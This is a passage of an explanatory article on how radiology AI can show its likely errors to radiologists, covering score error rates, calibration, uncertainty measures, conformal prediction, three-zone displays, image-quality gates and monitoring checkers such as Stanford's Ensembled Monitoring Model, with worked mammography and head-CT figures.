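Two radiologists tested the videos on 240 positive AI results, half of them false. They rated their confidence in each result from 1 to 5, once with the video and a heatmap made from it and once with three conventional heatmaps. A useful explanation should raise confidence in true positives and lower it in false ones. Compared with the conventional heatmaps, the videos raised confidence in true positives by 0.15 points (p = 0.01). They also raised confidence in false positives by 0.04 points, though this change could be chance (p = 0.57).

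The videos did better for masses, where confidence rose by 0.25 points for true positives and fell by 0.15 for false positives. With six types of finding and only 20 false positives of each, one type could easily show a benefit by chance. The radiologists only rated their confidence, so the study doesn't show whether they would have overruled more errors.

Both radiologists favoured the videos, which they found more intuitive. Given Tang and colleagues' results, their preference is weak evidence. Counterfactual images are worth testing further on devices and other objects that software mistakes for disease, but they aren't yet a reason to choose one product over another.

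### When the AI shows nothing

None of these displays can point to a lesion the AI has missed. Showing normal images from other patients would probably make the radiologist more confident in the wrong answer. A counterfactual could add disease to the image until the AI reported it, but this would show what the AI can recognise, not where the missed lesion is.

The 2022 experiment included one such miss. A radiograph showed a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up through the diaphragm, but the simulated AI sometimes labeled it normal. Only ten of the 48 physicians who received that incorrect advice gave the correct diagnosis, five in each group, compared with 149 of the 170 who received correct advice. All of them had opened the radiograph before they saw the advice. The experiment had no unaided group, so it can't show how many would have found the hernia without advice.

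The software could list what it has checked, and especially what it has not. The screen might read "Nodules up to 30 mm: none found. Larger masses and rib fractures: not checked. Lung bases: missing from image." This would suit software like the nodule detector that Maiter and colleagues tested, because most of the visible cancers it missed were not nodules. A warning about missing lung bases would also distinguish an incomplete examination from a normal one.

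The list can't help when the software has looked for nodules but missed one. "None found" might then reassure the radiologist more than a blank screen would. A safer list would put the unchecked findings first and leave out the reassuring results. Radiologists may also stop reading a list that never changes, so warnings about the particular image should be the most prominent.

The software could also show candidates, meaning places that looked slightly suspicious but scored below the threshold. This might reveal lesions that the AI nearly reported. The extra work for radiologists depends on how many other candidates appear. In the pooled Transpara results given earlier, lowering the threshold from 9 to 3 would turn ten missed cancers per 10,000 examinations into positive results, but it would also add 6,100 false positives, or 610 for each extra cancer.

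Few radiologists could check that many marks carefully. A hospital could show only the highest-scoring candidate, and only after the radiologist has finished her own search. It should probably leave out the score, because the Nottingham readers may have treated low scores as a reason to dismiss a mark.

None of the experiments above tested either remedy. A hospital could start by collecting cancers from its own archive that the software missed and rerunning the software with a lower threshold. It could then count how many of those cancers receive a candidate in the right place, and how many false candidates radiologists would have to check to find them.

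## Showing how likely an AI result is to be wrong

Most AI scores only rank images by how suspicious they look, so "35%" beside a mark usually doesn't mean a 35% chance of cancer, though a radiologist could easily read it that way. The chance of disease at a given score depends on the product, its version and the patients. A hospital can work out that chance from its own past cases and show it with the result. This could help radiologists decide which marks deserve a longer look, but it helps much less with cancers that get low scores.

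### What a raw score means

*Is a score enough?* (Bernstein, van Assen and colleagues, 2025) lists six problems with showing only a score. The most basic is that products use different scales. One mammography product scores from 1 to 10, and another gives percentages. A radiologist may have to switch between scales many times a day, sometimes for the same patient.

Transpara's examination score also runs from 1 to 10, but it is a ranking. The vendor sets it so that roughly 10% of examinations receive each score, according to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*. In the example of 10,000 mammograms, about 1,000 would score 10. Even if all 60 cancers were among them, only 6% of the women with that score would have cancer.

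Transpara also scores individual lesions from 1 to 100. In *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases*, the vendor's categories were low risk up to 42, intermediate from 43 to 74, and elevated from 75. A score of 10 therefore means low risk on this scale, but it is the worst result on Transpara's other scale.

Software updates can change what a score means while the scale stays the same. If a vendor makes its software less likely to flag images, an image that used to score 3 may now score 2, and the radiologist may not know why. Zeng and colleagues found that error rates at the same Transpara threshold varied between studies, partly because the studies used different versions.

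The share of examinations an AI flags also depends on the X-ray machine. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, the same threshold flagged 23.5% of examinations from Siemens machines and 5.0% of those from Philips machines. Of the 16 screen-detected cancers that scored below the threshold, 12 came from the Philips machines. A cut-off chosen to flag a set share of patients can also flag a different share in practice. HealthDay's *AI Risk Stratification Can ID High-Risk Women From Screening Mammograms* (2026) describes a clinic that meant to flag the 10% of women at highest risk but flagged 12.7% (525 of 4,145).

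Without guidance on how to interpret AI scores, radiologists make up their own rules. One may think that a score of 2 warrants a biopsy while a colleague waits for a 3, and either may change her mind as she gets used to the software. Colours don't solve this, because many products use red and green for high and low risk, which can be hard to tell apart for the about 8% of men of European descent who have red-green colour blindness.

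### Error rates for each score

Bernstein and colleagues propose showing two error rates with each score. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the share of examinations with that score or higher that had no cancer. The false omission rate (FOR) is the share of examinations with a lower score that did have cancer. In their example, a radiologist who sees a score of 0.2 also sees that the FDR is 98% and the FOR is 0.24%.

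They hypothesize that the error rates will make radiologists more consistent and more accurate, especially by reducing false positives. To test this, they suggest having radiologists read the same images twice, about 30 days apart, once with scores alone and once with scores and error rates. Half would start with each version.

The group's data papers report the rates but don't include this test. *A universal translator for AI scores* (Chung, Bernstein and colleagues, 2025) gives them for 130,712 screening mammograms, 907 of them with cancer. Between the low and high ends of the scores, the false discovery rate (FDR) fell from 99.27% to 60.98%, and the false omission rate (FOR) rose from 0.03% to 0.65%.

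Two of those four figures give a radiologist almost no information. Across the whole collection, 99.31% of mammograms showed no cancer, so an FDR of 99.27% only means that nearly every mammogram scored above the lowest threshold. Likewise, the FOR of 0.65% at the highest threshold is close to the overall cancer rate of 0.69%.

Other evidence on disclosing error rates is indirect. Jurors were more lenient towards radiologists when they knew the rates, but they weren't reading images. In Matsumoto and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment, the readers knew that the AI had a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, and Reader 2 still missed nearly every lesion without a box. An overall accuracy figure doesn't show which results to doubt. Error rates tied to the score might work better, because they differ between patients.

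### Calculating the rates on local cases

A hospital needs past examinations with known outcomes and the software it plans to use.

1. Collect consecutive examinations with enough follow-up. In their study of 114,229 mammograms, Bernstein and colleagues counted an examination as positive if pathology confirmed cancer within 12 months. They counted it as negative only if the woman had at least 12 months of follow-up without a diagnosis.
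2. Run the current version of the software on all of them and record the scores.
3. For each possible threshold, count the examinations and the cancers on either side of it.
4. Divide the cancer-free examinations at or above the threshold by all examinations there to get the FDR. Divide the cancers below the threshold by all examinations there to get the FOR.
5. Draw many random samples from the cases, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the rates in each to see how much they vary by chance. Bernstein and colleagues used 1,000 samples.
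6. Repeat the work after a software update or a change of imaging equipment.

The 2025 comment recommends using local cases, rather than the vendor's published sensitivity and specificity, to estimate how likely an AI result is to be wrong. Correcting the vendor's figures for local prevalence may not be enough, because the software's sensitivity may also differ in local patients.

Because cancers are rare, a hospital's local data may include too few to estimate the FOR precisely. In the running example, a hospital with 10,000 past mammograms would have nine cancers below the threshold, but chance could easily have made that four or 17. The FOR could then be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.19%, so showing "0.10%" on the screen would make it look more precise than it is. A hospital with two makes of X-ray machine has even fewer cancers to count for each make.

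### Flags with different scores

The FDR of 95.1% in the 10,000-mammogram example is an average over 1,045 flagged mammograms. Suppose they fall into three score bands:

| Score band | Mammograms | Cancers | FDR within the band | FDR for this band and all higher ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 800 | 6 | 99.3% | 95.1% |
| Middle | 185 | 15 | 91.9% | 81.6% |
| High | 60 | 30 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

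If the software showed a 95.1% chance of error beside every flag, a radiologist would think a woman in the high band had a 4.9% chance of cancer, when the true figure is 50%.

The proposal to treat each score as a threshold avoids that mistake, because the figure changes with the score. But it still makes most flags look more serious than they are. The rate for a woman in the low band is calculated from everyone who scored at least as high as she did, so her chance of cancer appears to be 4.9% when it is 0.75%, barely above the 0.6% for everyone screened.

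Real scores follow the same pattern. Bernstein and colleagues published counts for each threshold of the Mirai model, and subtracting one threshold's counts from the next gives the cancer rate within each band:

| Mirai score | Mammograms | Cancers | Cancer rate within the band | Cancer rate for this band and all higher ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 or less | 85,220 | 223 | 0.26% | 0.76% |
| Over 0.20, up to 0.50 | 22,286 | 252 | 1.1% | 2.2% |
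| Over 0.50, up to 0.80 | 6,403 | 292 | 4.6% | 5.8% |
| Over 0.80 | 320 | 97 | 30.3% | 30.3% |

Some negative results are also more likely to be wrong than others. With the threshold at 0.20, the FOR is 0.26%. But 100 of the 21,293 mammograms that scored between 0.10 and 0.20 had cancer, a rate of 0.47%. A radiologist who saw only the overall FOR would underestimate the risk of cancer when a score is just below the threshold.

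Cancers also cluster among the highest scores from other software. *Artificial Intelligence Could Help Prioritize Mammograms for Faster Follow-Up* (Miglioretti, 2026) reports that half of the cancers found at screening were in the 2% of mammograms that the AI scored highest.

A hospital that shows error rates should therefore calculate them for each band of scores. It could print them as counts, such as "46 of 1,000 mammograms with this score had cancer". Three or four bands are probably enough, because narrow ones contain too few cancers for a precise estimate. Even with 114,229 mammograms, the 30.3% in Mirai's top band could plausibly be anything from 25% to 35%.

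Band rates also carry risks. A radiologist who learns that 99.3% of low-band flags are false may stop checking them, and would then ignore correct marks on six cancers. The rates also average over very different images. In the middle band, 8.1% of women have cancer, but a woman with a spiculated mass is far more likely to have it than one with an old, coarse calcification.

The radiologist has to adjust the rate for what she sees. The readers in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment went wrong at this step by counting the same evidence twice. She should adjust most for information the AI didn't have, such as an earlier mammogram that shows the same spot unchanged.

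### The effect of prevalence

As the 10,000-mammogram example showed, both error rates depend on prevalence. Odds make the reason easier to see:

odds of cancer after a positive result = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

In that example, a positive result multiplies the odds of cancer by 8.5. In screening, the odds are 60 to 9,940 before the AI result and 51 to 994 after a positive one, so the FDR is 95.1%. In a test set where half the cases are cancers, the odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 8.5 to 1, so the FDR is 10.5%.

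A negative result divides the odds of cancer by six. In the set where half the cases are cancer, the odds fall to 1 to 6, so the false omission rate (FOR) is 14.3%, compared with 0.10% in screening.

*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* gives counts from a real enriched sample of 13,896 examinations with 1,254 cancers. By subtraction, 2,155 examinations had the top score of 10, and 1,002 of those had cancer, so the FDR for that score was 53.5%. The FDR would be about 95% at the prevalence in the 10,000-mammogram example, provided the cancer-free women in the sample were typical of women who attend screening.

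Hospitals shouldn't copy error rates from published reader studies, and a screening service shouldn't use rates from a clinic for women with symptoms. Prevalence also complicates the test that Bernstein and colleagues suggest. If researchers use an enriched set of cases but display error rates from screening, those rates will be wrong for the cases in the experiment. If they display the rates for the enriched set instead, readers will learn to trust positive results that would mostly be false in practice.

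### Calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches how often patients with that score have the disease:

share of patients with disease, among those who score s = s

If the score is calibrated, 30 of every 100 patients who score 0.30 have the disease. Mirai's scores were not calibrated in Bernstein and colleagues' data, where only 4.6% of the women who scored between 0.50 and 0.80 had cancer within a year.

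A hospital can recalibrate a score by replacing it with the local frequency of disease among patients with that score. The band table does this roughly. Recalibration makes the number easier to interpret, but it leaves the patients in much the same order, so the AI gets no better at separating cancers from healthy tissue. In the running example, software that gave every woman a 0.6% risk would be perfectly calibrated but would not help a radiologist tell which women have cancer.

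### Predictive uncertainty

Some software also estimates how uncertain its result is. One common measure is entropy:

uncertainty = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the AI's estimated probability of cancer. The uncertainty is 1 when p is 50% and approaches 0 as p nears 0% or 100%. It is 0.47 when p is 10% and 0.08 when p is 1%.

RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a strategy that Verboom and colleagues tried on 41,469 past examinations from Dutch screening. The AI decides alone when its uncertainty is low, and two radiologists read the remaining examinations. The researchers chose the thresholds using half of the examinations and tested them on the other half.

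The AI's results were certain for 38% of the examinations. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.96 for these and 0.87 for the rest, so entropy identified the results that were more likely to be wrong. Recall and cancer detection were almost the same as with double reading. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result.

But even when the AI was certain, its sensitivity was 85.4%, so it missed about one cancer in seven. Two radiologists reading together had a sensitivity of 88.9%.

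Only one of the confidently dismissed cancers was one that radiologists had found at screening. The first radiologist had called that mammogram normal, but the second had noticed calcifications, which turned out to be ductal carcinoma in situ. The AI gave it a score of 30 and an uncertainty of 0.57, low enough to count as certain. Two other cancers, with scores of 40 and 44, had uncertainties of 0.86 and 0.98 and would have gone to the radiologists. (These scores aren't the p in the formula, since a p of 30% would give 0.88.)

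Entropy can't reveal a confident mistake, because it is calculated from the AI's probability of cancer. If the AI gives a woman with cancer a probability of 1%, the entropy is 0.08, the same as for a healthy woman with that probability. More elaborate methods might do better, but *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* reports that the simpler measures in the Dutch study worked at least as well as the more computationally demanding ones.

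That article also points out that the uncertainty covered only how the AI classified suspicious regions, not how it found them. If the AI never picks out the lesion, it can still report low uncertainty about a harmless region elsewhere in the breast.

Under Verboom and colleagues' strategy, radiologists don't read the examinations the AI is "certain" about, so they could not correct its mistakes on them. A hospital could instead have radiologists read every examination and show them the AI's uncertainty. The Dutch study used past readings, so it can't show how seeing the uncertainty would affect radiologists.

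### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a list of the diagnoses that remain plausible. The user chooses an acceptable error rate, α, and the method then guarantees that

probability that the list includes the true diagnosis ≥ 1 − α

Suppose a hospital chooses an α of 5%. Among its past patients, 95% of those with cancer had AI scores above 0.08, and 95% of those without cancer had scores below 0.60. A new patient who scores 0.05 gets the list "no cancer", because few patients with cancer score that low. One who scores 0.70 gets "cancer". One who scores 0.30 gets both, which tells the radiologist that the score doesn't rule out either.

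The method works with any AI, however poor, because a poor one produces more lists with both answers. It is well suited to tasks with several categories. *Three Applications of Conformal Prediction for Rating Breast Density in Mammography* (2022) applies it to one such task.

However, the 95% guarantee describes how often the method works across many patients, and is easily mistaken for the chance that a particular list is right. In the 10,000-mammogram example, a 5% error rate in each group means that three of the 60 women with cancer get the list "no cancer", and 497 of the 9,940 women without cancer get the list "cancer". At most 57 women with cancer can get the list "cancer", so about 90% or more of the women who get it don't have cancer.

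Setting the limits separately for women with and without cancer also matters. If the hospital had asked only for 95% of all lists to be correct, the software could have given every woman the list "no cancer" and been right 99.4% of the time.

The guarantee holds only if new patients resemble the past ones. If a new X-ray machine lowered the scores, more cancers would score below 0.08, and nothing on the screen would show this.

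Calibration, entropy and conformal prediction all start from the AI's own output, so none of them can distinguish a woman with cancer from healthy women with the same output. In the running example, the nine missed cancers are spread among 8,946 healthy women. If most of the nine have very low scores, all three methods will rate those results as unlikely to be wrong. To catch these cancers, the hospital needs another source of information, such as the radiologist's own reading or a separate monitoring model.

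### A display with three zones

Kim, Kim, Bahl and Do tested a simpler way to show uncertainty, which they presented at the RSNA conference in December 2026. Their display tells the radiologist whether she can rely on a positive AI result, can rely on a negative one, or should use her own judgment. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports these results:

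| | Sensitivity | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| Standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| Three-zone display | 95.0% | 94.6% |

The negative predictive value is the share of negative readings that are correct, or 1 − the false omission rate (FOR). Specificity did not differ significantly between the conditions.

An increase of more than 20 percentage points over standard AI is large, but the study was probably small. The three sensitivities match 37, 44 and 57 out of 60, so each may come from only 60 readings of cancers. Hall's summary gives the highest sensitivity as 93% instead of 95%, which would fit 56 out of 60. In a study of that size, even a noticeable change in specificity might not be statistically significant. Bahl calls for larger reader studies and for validation in diverse screening populations.

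The test set was also heavily enriched with cancer cases. Without AI, 33.6% of the women whom readers called normal had cancer, so unless the readers were worse than chance, more than a third of the women in the set must have had cancer. In screening, where about 0.6% of women have cancer, a reader who called every mammogram normal would have a negative predictive value of 99.4%. Radiologists therefore can't expect the rise in negative predictive value from 66.4% to 94.6% in practice, although part of the gain in sensitivity might carry over.

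Hall does not report how often readers corrected the AI's mistakes in each zone, which is the most important missing result. When a cancer falls in the "rely on negative" zone, readers are explicitly told to trust the wrong answer, so they could find it harder to catch than a cancer with no mark.

The zones probably come from a method that the same group published earlier in the year, in *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The hospital chooses a minimum positive predictive value (1 − FDR) and a minimum negative predictive value, and a program searches local data for the two cut-offs that meet these targets. Scores above the upper cut-off are in the rule-in zone, scores below the lower one are in the rule-out zone, and the rest are in the grey zone.

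The targets need care when disease is rare, because the negative one can be too easy to meet and the positive one too hard. In the running example, the hospital could put all 10,000 women in the rule-out zone and still meet a minimum negative predictive value of 99%. If it required 90% of positive results to be correct, none of the three bands would qualify, and the rule-in zone would be empty unless a few of the very highest scores met the target.

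Kim and colleagues compared two mammography products cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. One had an area under the ROC curve of 0.928, and the other 0.882. But when the researchers allowed no missed cancers in the rule-out zone, the product with the lower area could rule out 29.0% of the patients, and the other only 16.7%. The area under the curve is therefore a poor guide to how many negative results a radiologist can rely on.

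However, a cut-off chosen to miss no cancers in one sample is set just below the lowest-scoring cancer in that sample, so it could miss a lower-scoring cancer in the next group of patients.

Kim and colleagues also found that radiologists had been least accurate in the rule-out zone, where they flagged many healthy women. A trustworthy negative result from the AI could therefore prevent some unnecessary recalls. In the grey zone, both the radiologists and the AI did poorly. Showing "Use your own judgment" for these cases may remove a misleading hint, but it doesn't help radiologists with the cases they find hard.

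*A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) offers some theoretical support for using AI only at the extremes. Its models predict that radiologists can benefit from AI used this way even if it is no more accurate than they are. But one of the modelled rule-in thresholds flagged 5% of patients without cancer, which would be 497 healthy women in the running example.

### Choosing the threshold for a mark

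A hospital that can adjust its software also has to decide how high a score must be before a mark appears. Researchers often choose the threshold that maximises Youden's J:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Maximising Youden's J treats one percentage point of sensitivity as equal to one of specificity. In the running example, one point of sensitivity is 0.6 cancers and one point of specificity is about 99 false alarms, so maximising J means accepting up to about 166 false alarms to find one more cancer. In a test set that is half cancers, it means accepting up to one, and few hospitals would deliberately choose either ratio.

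It is better to count what each threshold would produce. The three bands give these options:

| Marks shown for | Marked cancers | False marks | Unmarked cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three bands | 51 | 994 | 9 |
| Middle and high bands | 45 | 200 | 15 |
| High band only | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Hiding the low-band marks would remove 794 false marks and six correct ones. If radiologists behave like the Nottingham readers, they would find about four of those six cancers without AI, but only two when the AI is on and shows nothing. A higher threshold would therefore lead to more missed cancers with concurrent reading than when radiologists record an opinion before seeing the AI's marks.

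A very high threshold produces few false marks but misses most cancers. RSNA reports that a set of algorithms tuned by their developers for high specificity had a median specificity of 98.7% and a median sensitivity of 27.6%. In the running example, such software would make about 130 false marks and miss 43 of the 60 cancers. Combining the ten best algorithms raised sensitivity to 67.8%, because they detected different cancers.

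Low thresholds are easier to compare by the cancers they miss than by their false discovery rate. In Bernstein and colleagues' data, the false discovery rate stayed between about 98% and 99% at every rule-out threshold they considered, while the false omission rate more than doubled between thresholds of 0.05 and 0.20. Developers can also build the criterion for dismissing a mammogram into the model's training, as *TRUST* (2026) does, instead of applying a threshold to a finished model.

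A hospital could use two cut-offs, showing middle- and high-band marks during reading and low-band marks only after the radiologist has recorded her opinion. She would then search without seeing the 800 low-band marks, nearly all of which are false, but could still catch any of the six cancers among them that she had missed.

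## Adding automatic checks on individual AI results

Some AI software flags its own uncertain results. For example, the haemorrhage detector in *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* (2026) flags results with confidence scores below 60%. This misses errors with high confidence scores, but a separate program can catch some of them by using other information, such as image quality, a second algorithm's result or the patient's record. These checks can run before the radiologist opens the images, unlike RADAR, which needs the radiologist's finished reading.

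### A checker and 1,000 results

Suppose a hospital's AI is wrong in 50 of 1,000 examinations, and a checker flags 70% of the wrong results and 10% of the correct ones.

| | AI wrong | AI correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35 | 95 | 130 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 855 | 870 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 35 of the 130 flagged results (27%) are wrong. Even so, a flagged result is about 16 times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one, so the radiologist can use the flags to decide where to spend her time. The drawback is that the other 870 results now look verified, but 15 of them are wrong.

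A checker's detection rate alone is a poor measure of its value, because the benefit also depends on how the radiologist responds. Suppose she corrects 20 of the AI's 50 errors without the checker. With it, she might correct 28 of the 35 errors it flags but only three of the 15 it doesn't, because those look endorsed. That makes 31 corrections, a gain of 11. If she also rejects one in ten of the 95 correct results that the checker flagged, she adds nine or ten new errors, and most of the gain disappears.

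### Gates before the AI result appears

The simplest check is an intended-use gate, which compares each examination with what the product supports. For example, Rayvolve, a commercial radiograph product, does not support images of the skull, face or teeth, according to *International Multicenter Validation of an Expanded AI Diagnostic System for 18 Pathologies* (2026). A gate could read the body part from the information stored with the image and block those examinations.

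That information can be wrong, so some gates examine the image itself. Without such a check, software may produce a probability even for the wrong kind of image. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives the example of a chest radiograph sent to a program designed for retinal photographs, and suggests that such mismatches may be fairly easy to detect.

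High accuracy is not very informative when the unsuitable images are easy to spot. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports 99% accuracy for a gate tested on 50 MRI images and 50 unsuitable ones, including photographs and X-rays. But a radiologist would be unlikely to believe a brain tumour result for a photograph anyway. The test did not include brain CT scans or MRI scans with artefacts, which are harder to detect and more likely to turn up in a hospital.

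Quality gates check images for problems such as blur, poor exposure and missing anatomy. The chest CT gate in *Quality-Gated CycleGAN with Frequency-Split Composition for Structure-Constrained Contrast-Like Enhancement* (2026) caught blur, reduced resolution and heavy compression in every image from outside the original hospital. It also rejected 7% to 16% of the unmodified images, depending on how the researchers converted them for display. At 400 examinations a day, that would be 28 to 63 needless rejections. A hospital would have to reset the thresholds using its own images.

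When an image fails an automatic check, the software should withhold its result, as the review *Artificial Intelligence in Acute Coronary Syndromes* (2026) recommends. It should also show the reason, because a blank screen would look like a negative result.

An image can pass a gate built on a radiologist's criteria and still lead the AI to a wrong result. *Inconsistency of AI in intracranial aneurysm detection* found that changes in image quality affected a commercial product more than they affected radiologists, and that the product's performance did not follow the usual relationship with radiation dose.

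### Detecting unusual images

A gate can also look for images that differ from the usual ones without specifying how. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tried this on past chest radiographs from an NHS trust:

1. RAD-DINO, an existing model, converts each radiograph into a long list of numbers that describe its appearance.
2. Principal component analysis condenses the list into a smaller set of scores that capture most of the variation between images.
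3. The program calculates how far each radiograph is from the average, using a measure called Hotelling's T².
4. It flags radiographs above a threshold.

If the scores are uncorrelated, the measure is

T² = sum of (distance from the average score / standard deviation)²

A radiograph that is three standard deviations from the average on one score and one standard deviation from the average on another has a T² of 3² + 1² = 10.

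The program flagged 78 of 898 radiographs (8.7%), and about 90% of those had a real quality problem. The 8.7% mostly reflects the threshold, which the researchers derived from the 90th percentile of T² in resampled data. A threshold set this way will flag a little under a tenth of the images used to set it, however good they are. The 90% is more encouraging, but a hospital would also need to know how many unflagged radiographs had similar problems.

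Luis and colleagues did not aim to measure the accuracy of the AI products, so their results don't show whether the AI was wrong more often on the flagged radiographs. A detector of unusual images is also unlikely to flag normal anatomy, such as a nipple that the AI mistakes for a nodule.

### Heatmaps as an automatic check

A program can also flag results whose heatmap falls in an implausible place. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, using two classifiers trained on radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They applied both at the NIH, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi, and examined 303,768 decisions from each.

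For each decision, they calculated

enrichment = share of the heatmap inside the chest region / share of the image that the region covers

If the chest region covers half of the image and contains 80% of the heatmap, enrichment is 1.6. A heatmap spread evenly over the image scores 1.

Enrichment barely distinguished true positives from false positives. Its area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is no better than guessing, was between 0.48 and 0.54 in five of the six combinations of classifier and site, and 0.62 in the sixth. The classifier's margin, meaning how far its score was above the threshold, did better, with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.69. Adding enrichment to a check that already used the margin raised the AUC by at most about 0.01.

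For one classifier, results with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more often wrong at the NIH but more often right in Hanoi. As a result, a checker tuned at the NIH did worse in Hanoi when it used enrichment than when it didn't. In Hanoi, 56.6% of this classifier's positive results were false. Keeping the half with the largest margins lowered that to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it only to 50.3%.

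These were academic classifiers, and the chest region was broad enough to include most things that software mistakes for disease. Still, the results give hospitals little reason to pay for a heatmap-based check.

### A second algorithm

A second algorithm trained for the same task might catch the first one's mistakes. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, ran three algorithms on the same 3,902 head CT examinations from a Stockholm hospital, 176 of which showed an intracranial haemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull).

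| Product | Sensitivity | Specificity | Most common false mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61.4% | 97.2% | Normal membrane folds and venous sinuses (85 of 110) |
| B | 63.6% | 97.5% | Brain tissue (23 of 98) |
| C (Aidoc) | 90.3% | 99.0% | Meningioma, a tumour that is usually benign (14 of 39) |

The products made different kinds of false positives, so they can be used to check each other. If A reports a haemorrhage along a membrane fold and C reports none, the radiologist has good reason to doubt A's finding.

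It also matters which product is the main one and which is the check. Product C missed only 17 haemorrhages in total, so it must have found at least 51 of the 68 that A missed, which would make it a valuable check on A. A would be a poor check on C because it would contradict at least 51 of C's 159 correct positive results and could identify at most 39 false ones. More than half of its warnings about positive results would therefore be wrong. A hospital with access to a better product should use it as the main one.

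Paying for several products may not be realistic. According to *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025), using several image models to check a commercial haemorrhage detector is prohibitively expensive.

The Stockholm figures probably overstate how well all three products perform. If both radiologists and all three products called an examination negative, the researchers accepted it as negative without further review. The count therefore excludes any haemorrhage that all five missed, and a second algorithm cannot catch misses that it shares with the first.

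### The Ensembled Monitoring Model

Researchers at Stanford built their own checker for a commercial product whose inner workings they could not see. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, call it the Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM). They tested it on 2,919 head CT studies with a haemorrhage detector cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. The EMM works in four steps:

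1. The researchers train five neural networks, the submodels, to detect haemorrhage. Here they used 18,370 studies from a public collection and networks of five different sizes and designs.
2. Each submodel analyses the new scan in blocks of 30 slices, averages the probabilities and gives a yes-or-no answer.
3. The EMM counts how many of the five answers match the commercial product's.
4. Cut-offs convert this count into a level of confidence, which the radiologist sees as green, yellow or red.

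| AI result | Submodels that agree | Confidence in the AI result | Suggested action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhage | 5 | Increased (green) | Rely on it more |
| Haemorrhage | 3 or 4 | Similar (yellow) | Treat it as usual |
| Haemorrhage | 0 to 2 | Decreased (red) | Set it aside and read the scan in the conventional way |
| No haemorrhage | 5 | Increased (green) | Rely on it more |
| No haemorrhage | 1 to 4 | Similar (yellow) | Treat it as usual |
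| No haemorrhage | 0 | Decreased (red) | Set it aside and read the scan in the conventional way |

The cut-offs are stricter for negative results, which turn red only if all five submodels report a haemorrhage. A later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), describes the possible responses as proceeding with certainty, taking a closer look or seeking a second opinion.

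No radiologist read scans with the EMM in this study. Radiologists gave advice on the cut-offs, and the researchers assumed that a radiologist would get every red case right. The results therefore show the most the flags could help. The cut-offs also seem to come from the same 2,919 studies, so the EMM may perform worse on new patients.

### Gains and losses at different prevalences

The test set contained 1,315 studies with a haemorrhage and 1,604 without, a prevalence of 45%. The commercial product missed the haemorrhage in 532 studies and raised 60 false alarms. Fang and colleagues resampled the studies to estimate results at prevalences of 30%, 15% and 5%.

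The reported gain is the percentage rise in the product's accuracy once radiologists have corrected the red cases. For positive results, it was 4.7%, 11% and 38% as prevalence fell. The 38% is a relative increase, with the share of positive results that are correct rising from about 46% to 63%. For negative results, the gains were 3.4%, 1.4% and 0.41%.

Counts are easier to judge. This table converts the published figures into approximate numbers per 1,000 patients:

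| Prevalence | AI result | Wrong results | Wrong and red | Wrong and green | Correct but red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Haemorrhage | 26 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 30% | No haemorrhage | 121 | 23 | 27 | 11 |
| 15% | Haemorrhage | 32 | 10 | 11 | 5 |
| 15% | No haemorrhage | 61 | 11 | 13 | 13 |
| 5% | Haemorrhage | 36 | 11 | 12 | 1 |
| 5% | No haemorrhage | 20 | 4 | 4 | 14 |

For positive results, the EMM works best where haemorrhage is rare. At 5% prevalence, it flags 11 false positives and only one correct result. Carey reports in *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model* that Larson, a lead researcher, also sees this as the EMM's main strength.

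Fang and colleagues conclude that flags on negative results are worthwhile only at 30% prevalence, because at lower prevalences the percentage of false alarms roughly matches or exceeds the percentage gain in accuracy. This comparison gives a needless second look about the same weight as a missed haemorrhage. At 5% prevalence, the EMM flags 18 negative results red, and about four of those patients have a haemorrhage. Many radiologists would accept rechecking 18 scans to find four haemorrhages, although they would have found some of them without the flags.

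A hospital should also check which prevalence applies to it. Carey's article links 30% with emergency patients and 15% with inpatients. But in Stanford's own count of 8,935 studies, the prevalence was 6.5% in emergency units, 9.1% in outpatients and 34.8% in inpatients.

The "wrong and green" column is more worrying. At every prevalence, wrong results turn green at least about as often as they turn red. In the full test set, 117 of the 532 missed haemorrhages (22%) turned green because all five submodels agreed with the wrong result, while about 19% turned red. A radiologist who searched green scans less carefully could lose as much as she gained from the red ones. Showing only the red flags would be safer, though she might still come to find the absence of a flag reassuring.

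To adapt the EMM to another disease, a hospital would need labelled scans to train new submodels. In the haemorrhage test, adding more data kept helping until around 10,000 studies. Four or five submodels seemed to be enough. According to the policy brief, performance also differed by gender, age and race, so the same colour may not be equally reliable for every patient.

### Why agreement is weaker evidence than it appears

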